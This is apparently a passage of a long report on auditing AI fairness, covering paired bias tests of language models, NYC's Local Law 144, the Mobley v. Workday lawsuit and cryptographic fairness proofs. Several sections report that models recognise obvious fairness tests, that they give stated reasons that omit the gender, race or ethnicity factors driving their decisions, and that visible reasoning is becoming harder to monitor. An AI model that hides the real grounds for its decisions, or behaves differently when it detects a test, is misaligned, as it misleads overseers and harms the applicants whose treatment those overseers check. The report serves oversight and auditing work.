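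The neutral result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging but limited. Gao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and asked for a single word, so there were no stated reasons to check. They gave the company's name and location but left out a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, the details that had brought out hidden biases before. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a racial gap of only 0.4 points in their test, but a gap of at least 6 points when Karvonen and Marks used Meta's description. An audit's design can affect its result, which is a problem for laws that require audits, such as New York's.

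### Different explanations for the same decision

A model could treat two people's applications equally and still explain the decisions unequally. If it gives one rejected applicant four reasons and another a single vague sentence, the second applicant has less to correct or contest. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this by telling five models the decision and asking them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments, each in two versions with different demographic details for the person.

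Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, including the length, tone and complexity of the explanations. But these results use the absolute difference between the two explanations, which is positive whenever they differ. Suppose a model writes 100 words about Emily and 110 about Jamal in one scenario, and the reverse in the next. The average absolute difference is 10 words, though both people received the same number of words in total. Two names from the same group, such as Emily and Anne, might produce the same figure. Without that comparison, these results can't show that group membership matters.

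The signed differences, which show which group got more, are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Only four of the 25 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those for Christians, though this comparison used only eight scenarios. Race made no significant difference.

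Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well to everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. Veldanda suspects that training built these inequalities into the models. But such instructions wouldn't remove ordinary variation between explanations either, so the result doesn't favour either account. There is some sign that models explain decisions less fully to Muslims, but it needs a larger test.

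### Can stated reasons still be useful evidence?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend stated reasons on the ground that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other AI models a decision, such as a diagnosis of heart disease, and asked them to predict the first model's decision about a slightly different patient. The predictors did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

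gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, for example, the gain is 20%, because the explanation added 5 of a possible 25 points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human and AI observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

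So the explanations are informative, but most of the gain came from having any sensible explanation of the answer. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had reached the same answer, the substitutes produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. The model's own explanations added the rest, which suggests that it has some knowledge of itself.

Explanations also sometimes made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average gain was lowest, at 6%, for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could let the car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the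 men.

Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing a protected attribute (sex, race or age) did not. They conclude that unfaithful explanations mostly arise because complicated judgments are hard to describe, not because models are trying to hide social bias.

This is compatible with the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If religion changes about 4 loan decisions in 100, an explanation that names income and debt but omits religion can still predict nearly all of the others. It would score well on Mayne and colleagues' measure but be useless to the few applicants whose religion made the difference. The measure averages over explanations, so it can miss the particular omissions that an overseer looking for discrimination needs to know about.

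Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased systems (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Stated reasons are worth reading mainly because they sometimes include an admission of discrimination, which is strong evidence. Reading them also takes little effort and can suggest which attributes to vary in a paired test. But an overseer can't treat a lack of admissions as reassurance, even when a model usually cites the factors that affect its decisions. In the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found 99 factors that significantly affected the decisions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By their criterion, the model openly cited 96 of them, and the three it left out all concerned gender, race or ethnicity.

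## New York's hiring audit law and the Workday lawsuit: checking fairness from outside

Researchers can run paired tests on any language model they can query, but a job applicant can't run them on the software an employer uses. In July 2023 New York City began requiring employers to have an independent auditor check some of this software and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the city's law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. In California, a rejected applicant named Derek Mobley has spent nearly four years trying to find out through a lawsuit whether hiring software discriminated against him.

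### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the "substantially assist or replace" standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. If recruiters see a score beside each résumé and treat it as one consideration among several, their employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

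An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit every year and post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex, race and ethnicity that the tool selects, and compares it with the share of the most selected group:

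impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Since January 2026, Illinois law has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, and it specifically forbids using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

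A New York employer with a ratio of 0.4 could still lose a lawsuit under other laws. Since December 2025, New York State law has expressly recognized claims of disparate impact, which means a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. To defend the practice, the employer has to show that it is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory alternative would do. The city law effectively requires only a published ratio, with no such justification. A low published ratio could also help somebody sue, so an employer that expects a low ratio has a reason to decide that the city law doesn't cover its tool.

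### What an impact ratio shows

Suppose a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men. The impact ratio for women is 0.67, so the tool fails American regulators' four-fifths test. If 50 women and 50 men applied, the tool selected 10 women and 15 men. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points

The 10-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors. A tool that ignored sex would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.87.

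With 500 women and 500 men, the standard error falls to 2.7 points, so the same gap is 3.7 standard errors and would happen by chance about once in 4,000 audits. The ratio is 0.67 in both cases, so a reader also needs to know how many people were in each group. Small groups are the hardest to check, and the city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Even with plenty of applicants, the impact ratio measures only statistical parity. If a job requires a license that 30% of the men and 20% of the women hold, a tool that only checks licenses will get a ratio of 0.67. A tool that selects applicants at random will get a ratio close to 1. So will a tool that selects the best-qualified men but picks the same share of women at random, although it treats qualified women badly.

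The city's rules allow an auditor to combine data from different employers that use the same tool, which can also hide a problem. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to each of two companies. The first company's version of the tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, and the second's selects 20% of men and 30% of women. Each company has a ratio of 0.67, but in the combined data, 250 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women are selected, which is a ratio of 1. A woman rejected by the first company could not learn from the combined ratio that the company selected women at a lower rate than men.

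### How employers and the city have applied the law

Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find public audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, student investigators then checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the fact that an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law or has decided that it doesn't use a covered tool.

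Nearly all the audits that the students found had impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with low ratios may not have published their audits. For example, if 100 employers commissioned audits and the 40 with low ratios found a reason not to publish, the public would see only the 60 with higher ratios.

Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) collected every audit they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. They had great difficulty finding and archiving the documents and extracting their figures. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that because the law's definitions were vague, auditors, vendors and employers had to settle among themselves what it required. Auditors also struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

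In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, published an assessment calling the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. The 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

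The department relies mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with a helpline that loses complaints, it would see little evidence even if violations were common. Applicants may also not know they have grounds to complain. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a Reuters report in French, cites experts who think lawsuits over hiring software are rare partly because many applicants don't know that employers use it.

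The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why it got so few complaints, look for violations without waiting for complaints, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its attitude may have changed since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and an early interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their hiring tools.

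### What more access lets an auditor establish

With only the published figures, an outsider can check the arithmetic and see whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. She can't tell whether the gap comes from the tool or from differences in applicants' qualifications, because the figures don't include information about qualifications.

With black-box access, she could tell these explanations apart by running paired tests, because the tool that only checks licenses would treat men and women alike. The tests would show whether the name changes the decision in the cases she tries. They wouldn't reveal a proxy she doesn't think to vary, and simple tests can miss biases that appear under realistic instructions. She would also have to trust that the company gave her the model it uses on real applicants, unless a cryptographic proof binds the company to one model.

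An auditor who can inspect the model and its data can look directly for the causes of unfair decisions. She can see which traits a simple model counts and by how much. With a language model, she can edit race out of its activations and see whether its decisions change, as Karvonen and Marks did. She can also use the training data to find out what the tool learned to predict. If "good candidate" meant someone whom past managers had promoted, the tool may have learned those managers' prejudices, and resubmitting applications would not reveal that source.

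*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and see its outputs. Access to a model's internals would let them run stronger tests, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it to see what it can do. Documentation, data and the developer's own test results would let them examine how the developer built the system and target their tests better. Companies object that such access endangers trade secrets, but the paper argues that technical, physical and legal safeguards can limit the risk.

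A company can make an unfair system look fair to an auditor with limited access. In August 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar proved in *Fairness Auditing* that checking more cases leaves less room for unfairness among the unchecked ones, but that an auditor with a limited budget can't rule it out.

Even full inspection has a gap that matters in hiring. It shows what the tool recommends, but not what recruiters do with the recommendation.

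### How an audit's design can move its verdict

Two honest auditors with the same access can also get different answers because they ask the model different questions. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same language models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this were true in general, an auditor could determine the result of an audit by choosing whether the model rates applicants individually or ranks them together.

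*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this in September with 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and used different names to signal race and gender. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

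The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order of the list. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the rankings, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. Given the uncertainty, the two effects could be equal, so it is safest to conclude that list order mattered about as much as race or gender. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each race in each position equally often.

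The models also recognized obvious fairness tests. When four applications were identical except for names that signaled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave ties every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties between names aren't evidence of a hidden preference. Because a tie is the right answer when applications are otherwise identical, this kind of ranking test can't show whether a model has a preference. To find out, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality, and the models then identified this as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time.

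As a check, the researchers reworded the instructions, and the comparison between Black and white applicants seemed to reverse. But the two groups had received different applications, and accounting for this shrank the effect from −0.32 to −0.01.

None of this shows that the five models are fair, because names were the only signal of race and gender, there were only 12 basic applications in each field, and the models mostly answered with their reasoning switched off. The researchers also planted disparities in the triage rankings to test what their method could detect. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't clearly distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Local Law 144's impact ratio comes with no similar test of how small a bias the audit could detect.

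### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that he alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. Of these, an audit under Local Law 144 would have covered only race.

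In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims continue. She thought it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, such as a protected trait. Her reasons were the large number of rejections, their timing, since some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, and his allegation that Workday's AI had learned from biased data.

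These facts are weak evidence of discrimination. A rejection at night, within an hour of applying, suggests that software made the decision, but not that the software was unfair. And so many people apply through Workday that some qualified applicants will get 100 rejections without any discrimination.

Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the plaintiff would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. Lin let the case proceed without deciding whether Workday's software discriminated against anybody, and no court has found that it did.

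In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact, as HR Dive reported.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 on the latest version of the complaint, from Mobley and three other plaintiffs. She let the claims under California's civil rights law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Jill Hughes's claim that the tools may screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave can also proceed. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and struck out a theory that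 Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so she did not rule on their merits either. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against her decision on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### "Our customers decide"

Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits.

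The last point doesn't answer Hughes, because a tool can ignore disability and still mark people down for gaps in their work history caused by illness.

The claim that customers make the decisions is more important. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) disputes it, arguing that reviewers come in only after the software has made a recommendation and tend to defer to it, and that the records then show their approval as a human decision. The résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that this is a realistic worry, but it doesn't prove that Workday's customers defer to the software, and some of them may barely look at the scores. An employer's records could settle the matter by showing how often its recruiters interview people whom the tool ranked low.

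An employer in New York can use the same answer to avoid an audit, by saying that its recruiters decide and the tool's score is only one factor. If courts also accepted this answer from vendors, a rejected applicant would have no audit to read and could sue only the employer, which may know little about how the tool works.

In June, Lin rejected one version of the argument, Workday's claim that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. She held that a company acting on employers' behalf can be directly liable for its own part in the process.

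### What the lawsuit has disclosed

When a company commissions an audit, it chooses the auditor, and the public gets a summary. In a lawsuit, the company's opponents ask the questions, and a judge decides which ones it must answer. This should produce better evidence, since a company with something to hide can't decide on its own what to leave out. In July 2025, for example, Judge Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that used its HiredScore AI features. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Workday had objected that these features arrived only after Mobley sued.

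But the plaintiffs have failed to get the two things that an auditor would want most. One is the data from Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026 that Workday could keep this data secret under attorney-client privilege. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. The plaintiffs pointed out that a public Workday fact sheet mentioned the testing, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests' existence did not waive the privilege.

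Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing anyone the results. A company could say this whether its results were good or bad, so the claim is almost no evidence of fairness. The secrecy isn't strong evidence of bad results either, since a cautious lawyer would also want to keep good results privileged. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing to get this protection. If many companies follow the advice, outsiders will never see the most informative tests.

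Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to get the data on demand. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement.

She did order Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by sex, race and type of job, and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so these records are relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. But employee counts are a poor substitute for applicant data because they don't include the people the company rejected.

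### Eighteen standard deviations

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring individually. Their expert put the disparity in rejections at more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

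If the figures are right, chance doesn't explain the disparity. But they don't show the size of the disparity, because the number of standard deviations also depends on the number of applicants. Suppose employers advance 20% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants, with 10,000 people in each group. The gap is about 18 standard deviations and the impact ratio is 0.55. With a million people in each group, rates of 20% and 19% also give about 18 standard deviations, but the impact ratio is 0.95, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The figures also don't show whether the software caused the disparity.

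Workday filed its reply on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argued that the case lumps together three features, built by two companies, which each customer switches on and configures. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation and had not analyzed age, because the data contained no ages.

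In a second filing, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, saying there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of them. If she agrees, Workday wants her to dismiss their claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). But Workday's customers hold some of the missing evidence, and a rejected applicant cannot know whether a particular employer had switched on the scoring feature.

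Workday points out that the plaintiffs' written statements report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined this lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their statements would mostly describe rejection whether or not the software was biased. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the software made no difference.

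A better test would use data on all applicants, including the successful ones, to check whether the gap between groups is wider at employers that had the feature on, or widened when an employer turned it on. Beeler did not make Workday obtain those data. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

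## Cryptographic proofs of fairness: checking a claim without seeing the model

Workday kept the data from its bias tests secret, and Dun and Bradstreet Austria tried to keep its scoring formula secret, so outsiders had to trust each company's account of what its software did. Cryptography lets a company prove certain facts about its model while keeping the model secret, and other people can check the proof without trusting the company.

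### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes which model a claim is about without revealing the model. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 50 points and wants to commit to this cutoff. It writes down "50" followed by a long random number, runs both through a scrambling function called a hash, and publishes the string of characters that comes out. Nobody can work back from the string to the cutoff, and the lender can't later find a different cutoff that gives the same string. Without the random number, a competitor could hash every cutoff from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. A lender can commit to millions of model weights in the same way.

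A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a standard example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, she would be right half the time, so 20 correct answers in a row would happen by luck about once in a million attempts. Ben becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

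Many modern systems replace this back-and-forth with a file that anyone can check. In a fairness proof, the secret is the model. The statement being proved might be that the model behind a published commitment gives the same decision to a man and a woman with identical finances.

### FairProof: a certificate for one applicant

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, designed a system that gives each loan applicant a personal certificate of individual fairness, the standard that requires similar people to get the same decision. Two people count as similar if their files are close once protected attributes are left out. The certificate is the largest number ε for which this holds:

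distance(x, a) ≤ ε implies decision(x) = decision(a)

Here a is the applicant's file, x is any other possible file, and the distance ignores protected attributes. The process has five steps:

1. Before taking applications, the company commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. A woman applies, and the model makes its decision.
3. The company takes a version of her file for each combination of protected attributes and calculates how far her other data would have to move to reach a point where the decision changes. This type of neural network divides the space of possible files into regions with flat walls, and within each region it follows a simple linear formula. The search starts in her region and works outwards, always taking the nearest wall next, until it reaches one where the decision changes.
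4. The smallest of these distances becomes the certificate. To save work, the company measures the distance to the endless plane containing each wall, which is never further away than the wall itself. This can make the certificate too low but not too high.
5. The company generates a proof that the decision and the certificate both come from the committed model, and the applicant's computer checks it.

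The applicant learns the decision and the certificate, and that the company calculated both as promised. She also learns the network's layout and how many walls the search went through, but she doesn't see the weights.

Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets about income and credit, using tiny networks with two hidden layers. The largest had about 130 parameters. Generating a proof took an average of 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant, plus some advance preparation. One proof for a German credit dataset was 43.5 kilobytes. UCSD ML (2024), the research group's summary, reports a proof size of 200 kilobytes and a checking time of about three seconds at most.

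### What the certificate measures

Suppose a lender gives one point for each €1,000 of income, requires 50 points, and ignores gender. It refuses a woman who earns €44,000, and her certificate is 6 because her income would have to rise by €6,000 to change the decision. A woman who earns €49,000 gets a certificate of 1. A low certificate may therefore mean only that someone was close to the cutoff, so it is weak evidence of discrimination.

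Suppose the lender adds eight points for being a man. The woman who earns €44,000 still has 44 points and is refused, but a man with the same income has 52 and gets the loan. By the definition above, her certificate should be zero, because changing only her gender changes the decision. But the algorithm that Yadav and colleagues set out gives 2. It calculates her distance from the cutoff as a woman, €6,000, and as a man, €2,000, and returns the smaller one. The published steps don't compare the two decisions.

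The company could close this gap by including one extra check in the proof. Without it, a lender that gives men extra points could send this woman a positive certificate with a valid proof. The experiments were unlikely to expose the problem because the researchers didn't compare a model that favoured men with one that ignored gender. They made their "fair" and "unfair" models by varying a training setting that discourages overfitting, and the certificates were higher for the models that overfitted less.

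### Proving a group standard

A personal certificate can't show how a company treats men and women overall. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a company prove that the gap in approval rates or error rates between two groups is below a public limit.

The company first commits to its model and proves that the model meets the limit on a dataset the company chose. Each customer who then gets a decision sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the answer. Later, the company proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor also picks random records from each group, and the company has to prove that each one matches the customer's commitment and that the answer came from the committed model. The auditor sees neither the model nor the applications.

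Spot checks are enough because a company can't shift the gap much without falsifying many records. To misstate it by ε, the company must falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks ν records from each group, then:

chance of escaping ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 records from each group, a company that understates the gap by one percentage point escapes detection about five times in a billion. One that understates it by a quarter of a point could escape detection almost 1% of the time, but it gains little.

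Each customer waits about a quarter of a second, and the audit takes about 83 minutes for a simple model. For a network with 42.5 million parameters and a million customers, Franzese and colleagues' estimates add up to about 115 days.

To meet the limit, OATH gives each group its own cutoff. If a lender requires 50 points from men and 45 from women, it will approve a woman with 47 points and refuse a man with the same score. The lender could prove that its approval rates are nearly equal, but a correct individual certificate for either applicant would be zero. In the United States, where lenders may not consider gender, the model could be unlawful even though its proof of fairness is valid.

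### Proving fair training

*Confidential-PROFITT*, a 2023 paper by Shamsabadi and colleagues, covers training decision trees, models that sort people using a series of questions about their data. Its training method limits how much each question reveals about a protected attribute. If a question about occupation would send most men one way and most women the other, the method penalizes that question. The company then proves that it followed the method. The proof took less than two minutes on each of four datasets.

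The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) points out that this avoids the risk of an auditor testing a finished model on unrepresentative data. But the evidence that the method leads to fair results is empirical. Limiting the questions made the trees less unfair in the experiments, but it may help less with another company's data. Franzese and colleagues also object that a dishonest company could train its model on an easy dataset on which it looks fair, even though it would treat real customers unfairly.

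*ZKBoost* (2026) extends proofs of training to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. It lets a company prove that it trained the model correctly on a committed dataset. This helps catch a company that lies about its data, but it doesn't detect past discrimination in the data.

### Larger models

FairProof's search becomes impractical for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with PANDA, a system that bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. The company finds the lines outside the proof and proves only that they are valid, which takes much less computation than proving every step of the search.

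*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proved that a still larger network met a group standard. It calculates an upper limit on the gap in approval rates from the model's weights and public statistics, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes. The method can handle a larger network because it doesn't run the network on anybody's data.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
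|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | About 130 parameters | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes | About 3 seconds at most | Up to 200 KB |
| FairZK (2025) | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes | 16 seconds | 1,175 MB |
| PANDA (2026) | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds | 17 to 32 MB |

These are large advances in speed, but the two newer systems have proved less about fairness than a reader might infer from the table. PANDA's largest tests checked whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit would alter the model's answer. On a FairProof income model, PANDA generated a proof in about half the time FairProof took. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues left out the components that keep the model secret, which they expect would increase the time only modestly. Their method also can't prove every true claim, so a company's failure to produce a certificate is not evidence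 that its model is unfair.

FairZK's upper limit is too loose to mean much on its own. A gap in approval rates can't be larger than 1 (100 percentage points), but every limit Zhang and colleagues report is above 1. Two of their networks, trained on the same income data, had real gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 but proved limits of 57.0 and 54.8. Zhang and colleagues say the limits are still useful for comparing models with the same design, and in their tests a lower limit always went with a smaller gap. They suggest publishing reference scores from public models, which could help a regulator rank similar models but wouldn't tell an applicant how large the gap was.

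*ZK-SR117* (2026) is less ambitious and easier to interpret. It proves the actual gap between white and nonwhite applicants on real American mortgage data, in a form that anyone can check later without contacting the bank. The design also covers calibration and other measures, but the experiments tested only this gap.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A company can prove that it met a standard but not that the standard is the right one. FairProof's measure of similarity ignores gender but counts every other feature, so a graduate of a women's college may not count as similar to a man with the same finances. Yadav and colleagues say an expert can supply a better measure for each use, and OATH supports four group standards. Because the public statement includes the standard, a company can't secretly switch to a more convenient one. It can also prove its results by several standards, but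 when base rates differ between groups, it still has to choose which standards to fail.

The data may also be wrong. If a lender has recorded a woman's income as €24,000 instead of €44,000, it can still prove that it processed €24,000 correctly. Group proofs also depend on which data is chosen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, because a valid proof about data the company knew in advance may not hold for new people. The paper recommends auditing with fresh data that is independent of the model and its training.

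*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, the published version of the OATH research by Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, instead relies on data from actual customers. It assumes that customers tell the truth and leaves it to the law to punish those who don't. This seems reasonable for incomes on a loan form, but it doesn't help when the outcome data are the problem, as when arrests are used to measure crime.

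Cryptographic proofs are much better at addressing the risk that a company will show auditors one model and use another on customers. FairProof gives every applicant a proof that her decision came from the committed model, and applicants can compare commitments to confirm that they match. OATH uses spot checks to verify the same thing. Neither system covers people whom the model never assesses. A lender could advertise only to men, or send some applicants to an employee who decides without the software, and neither practice would appear in the records. OATH also assumes that the company and the auditor don't collude and that nobody invents customers.

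Finally, an employee may ignore the model's decision. OATH gives each customer a digitally signed copy of that decision, so if the model approved a customer and an employee then refused her, she could show that the employee hadn't followed it. But in Amsterdam, a flag from Smart Check only started an investigation, and no proof about the model could show how an investigator behaved in somebody's home.

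### Why the audience matters less

A person or an AI overseer checks a proof by running a program that accepts or rejects it. The result doesn't depend on who runs the program, how eloquent the AI is, or whether the applicant got the loan, although getting the loan strongly affects how fair people think the decision is.

A proof is about as strong as evidence can be for the exact statement it covers, but it may be weak evidence that a system is fair. Zhang and colleagues set their system to more than 100 bits of security, which means that forging a proof should take something like 2^100 attempts. But suppose the proof shows that a system meets a standard that all fair systems and half of the unfair ones meet. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so an overseer who was 70% confident that the system was fair should become about 82% confident. Using a standard that fewer unfair systems can meet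 would raise that figure, but better cryptography wouldn't.

An applicant who reads "mathematically proven fair" may believe much more than the proof supports. An AI overseer could make the same mistake if it checks the proof file but not the statement the file proves. In the example of the lender that gives men eight extra points, both would see the program accept the certificate of 2.

### Which parts of a fairness claim can be proved

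A company can prove claims about calculations on fixed inputs. It can prove that its committed model refused a particular woman, that it would also have refused a man with the same file, or that last year's gap in approval rates was below five percentage points.

A company can also use a cryptographic proof to show that it calculated an explanation correctly. *ExpProof* (2025) does this for LIME, one of the tools that explain a decision through a simpler model. The company commits in advance to the random numbers that LIME uses, so it can't keep rerunning the tool until it gets a convenient explanation. This is close to what Hinns and colleagues wanted for counterfactual explanations. But a correctly calculated LIME explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

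Such proofs would have suited CK's dispute with Dun and Bradstreet Austria. The company could have proved that her score came from her own data and the formula it had committed to, without disclosing the formula. It could also have proved what her score would have been if she were a man. If the commitment had covered all its customers, she would have had less need to see the credit details of 25 strangers.

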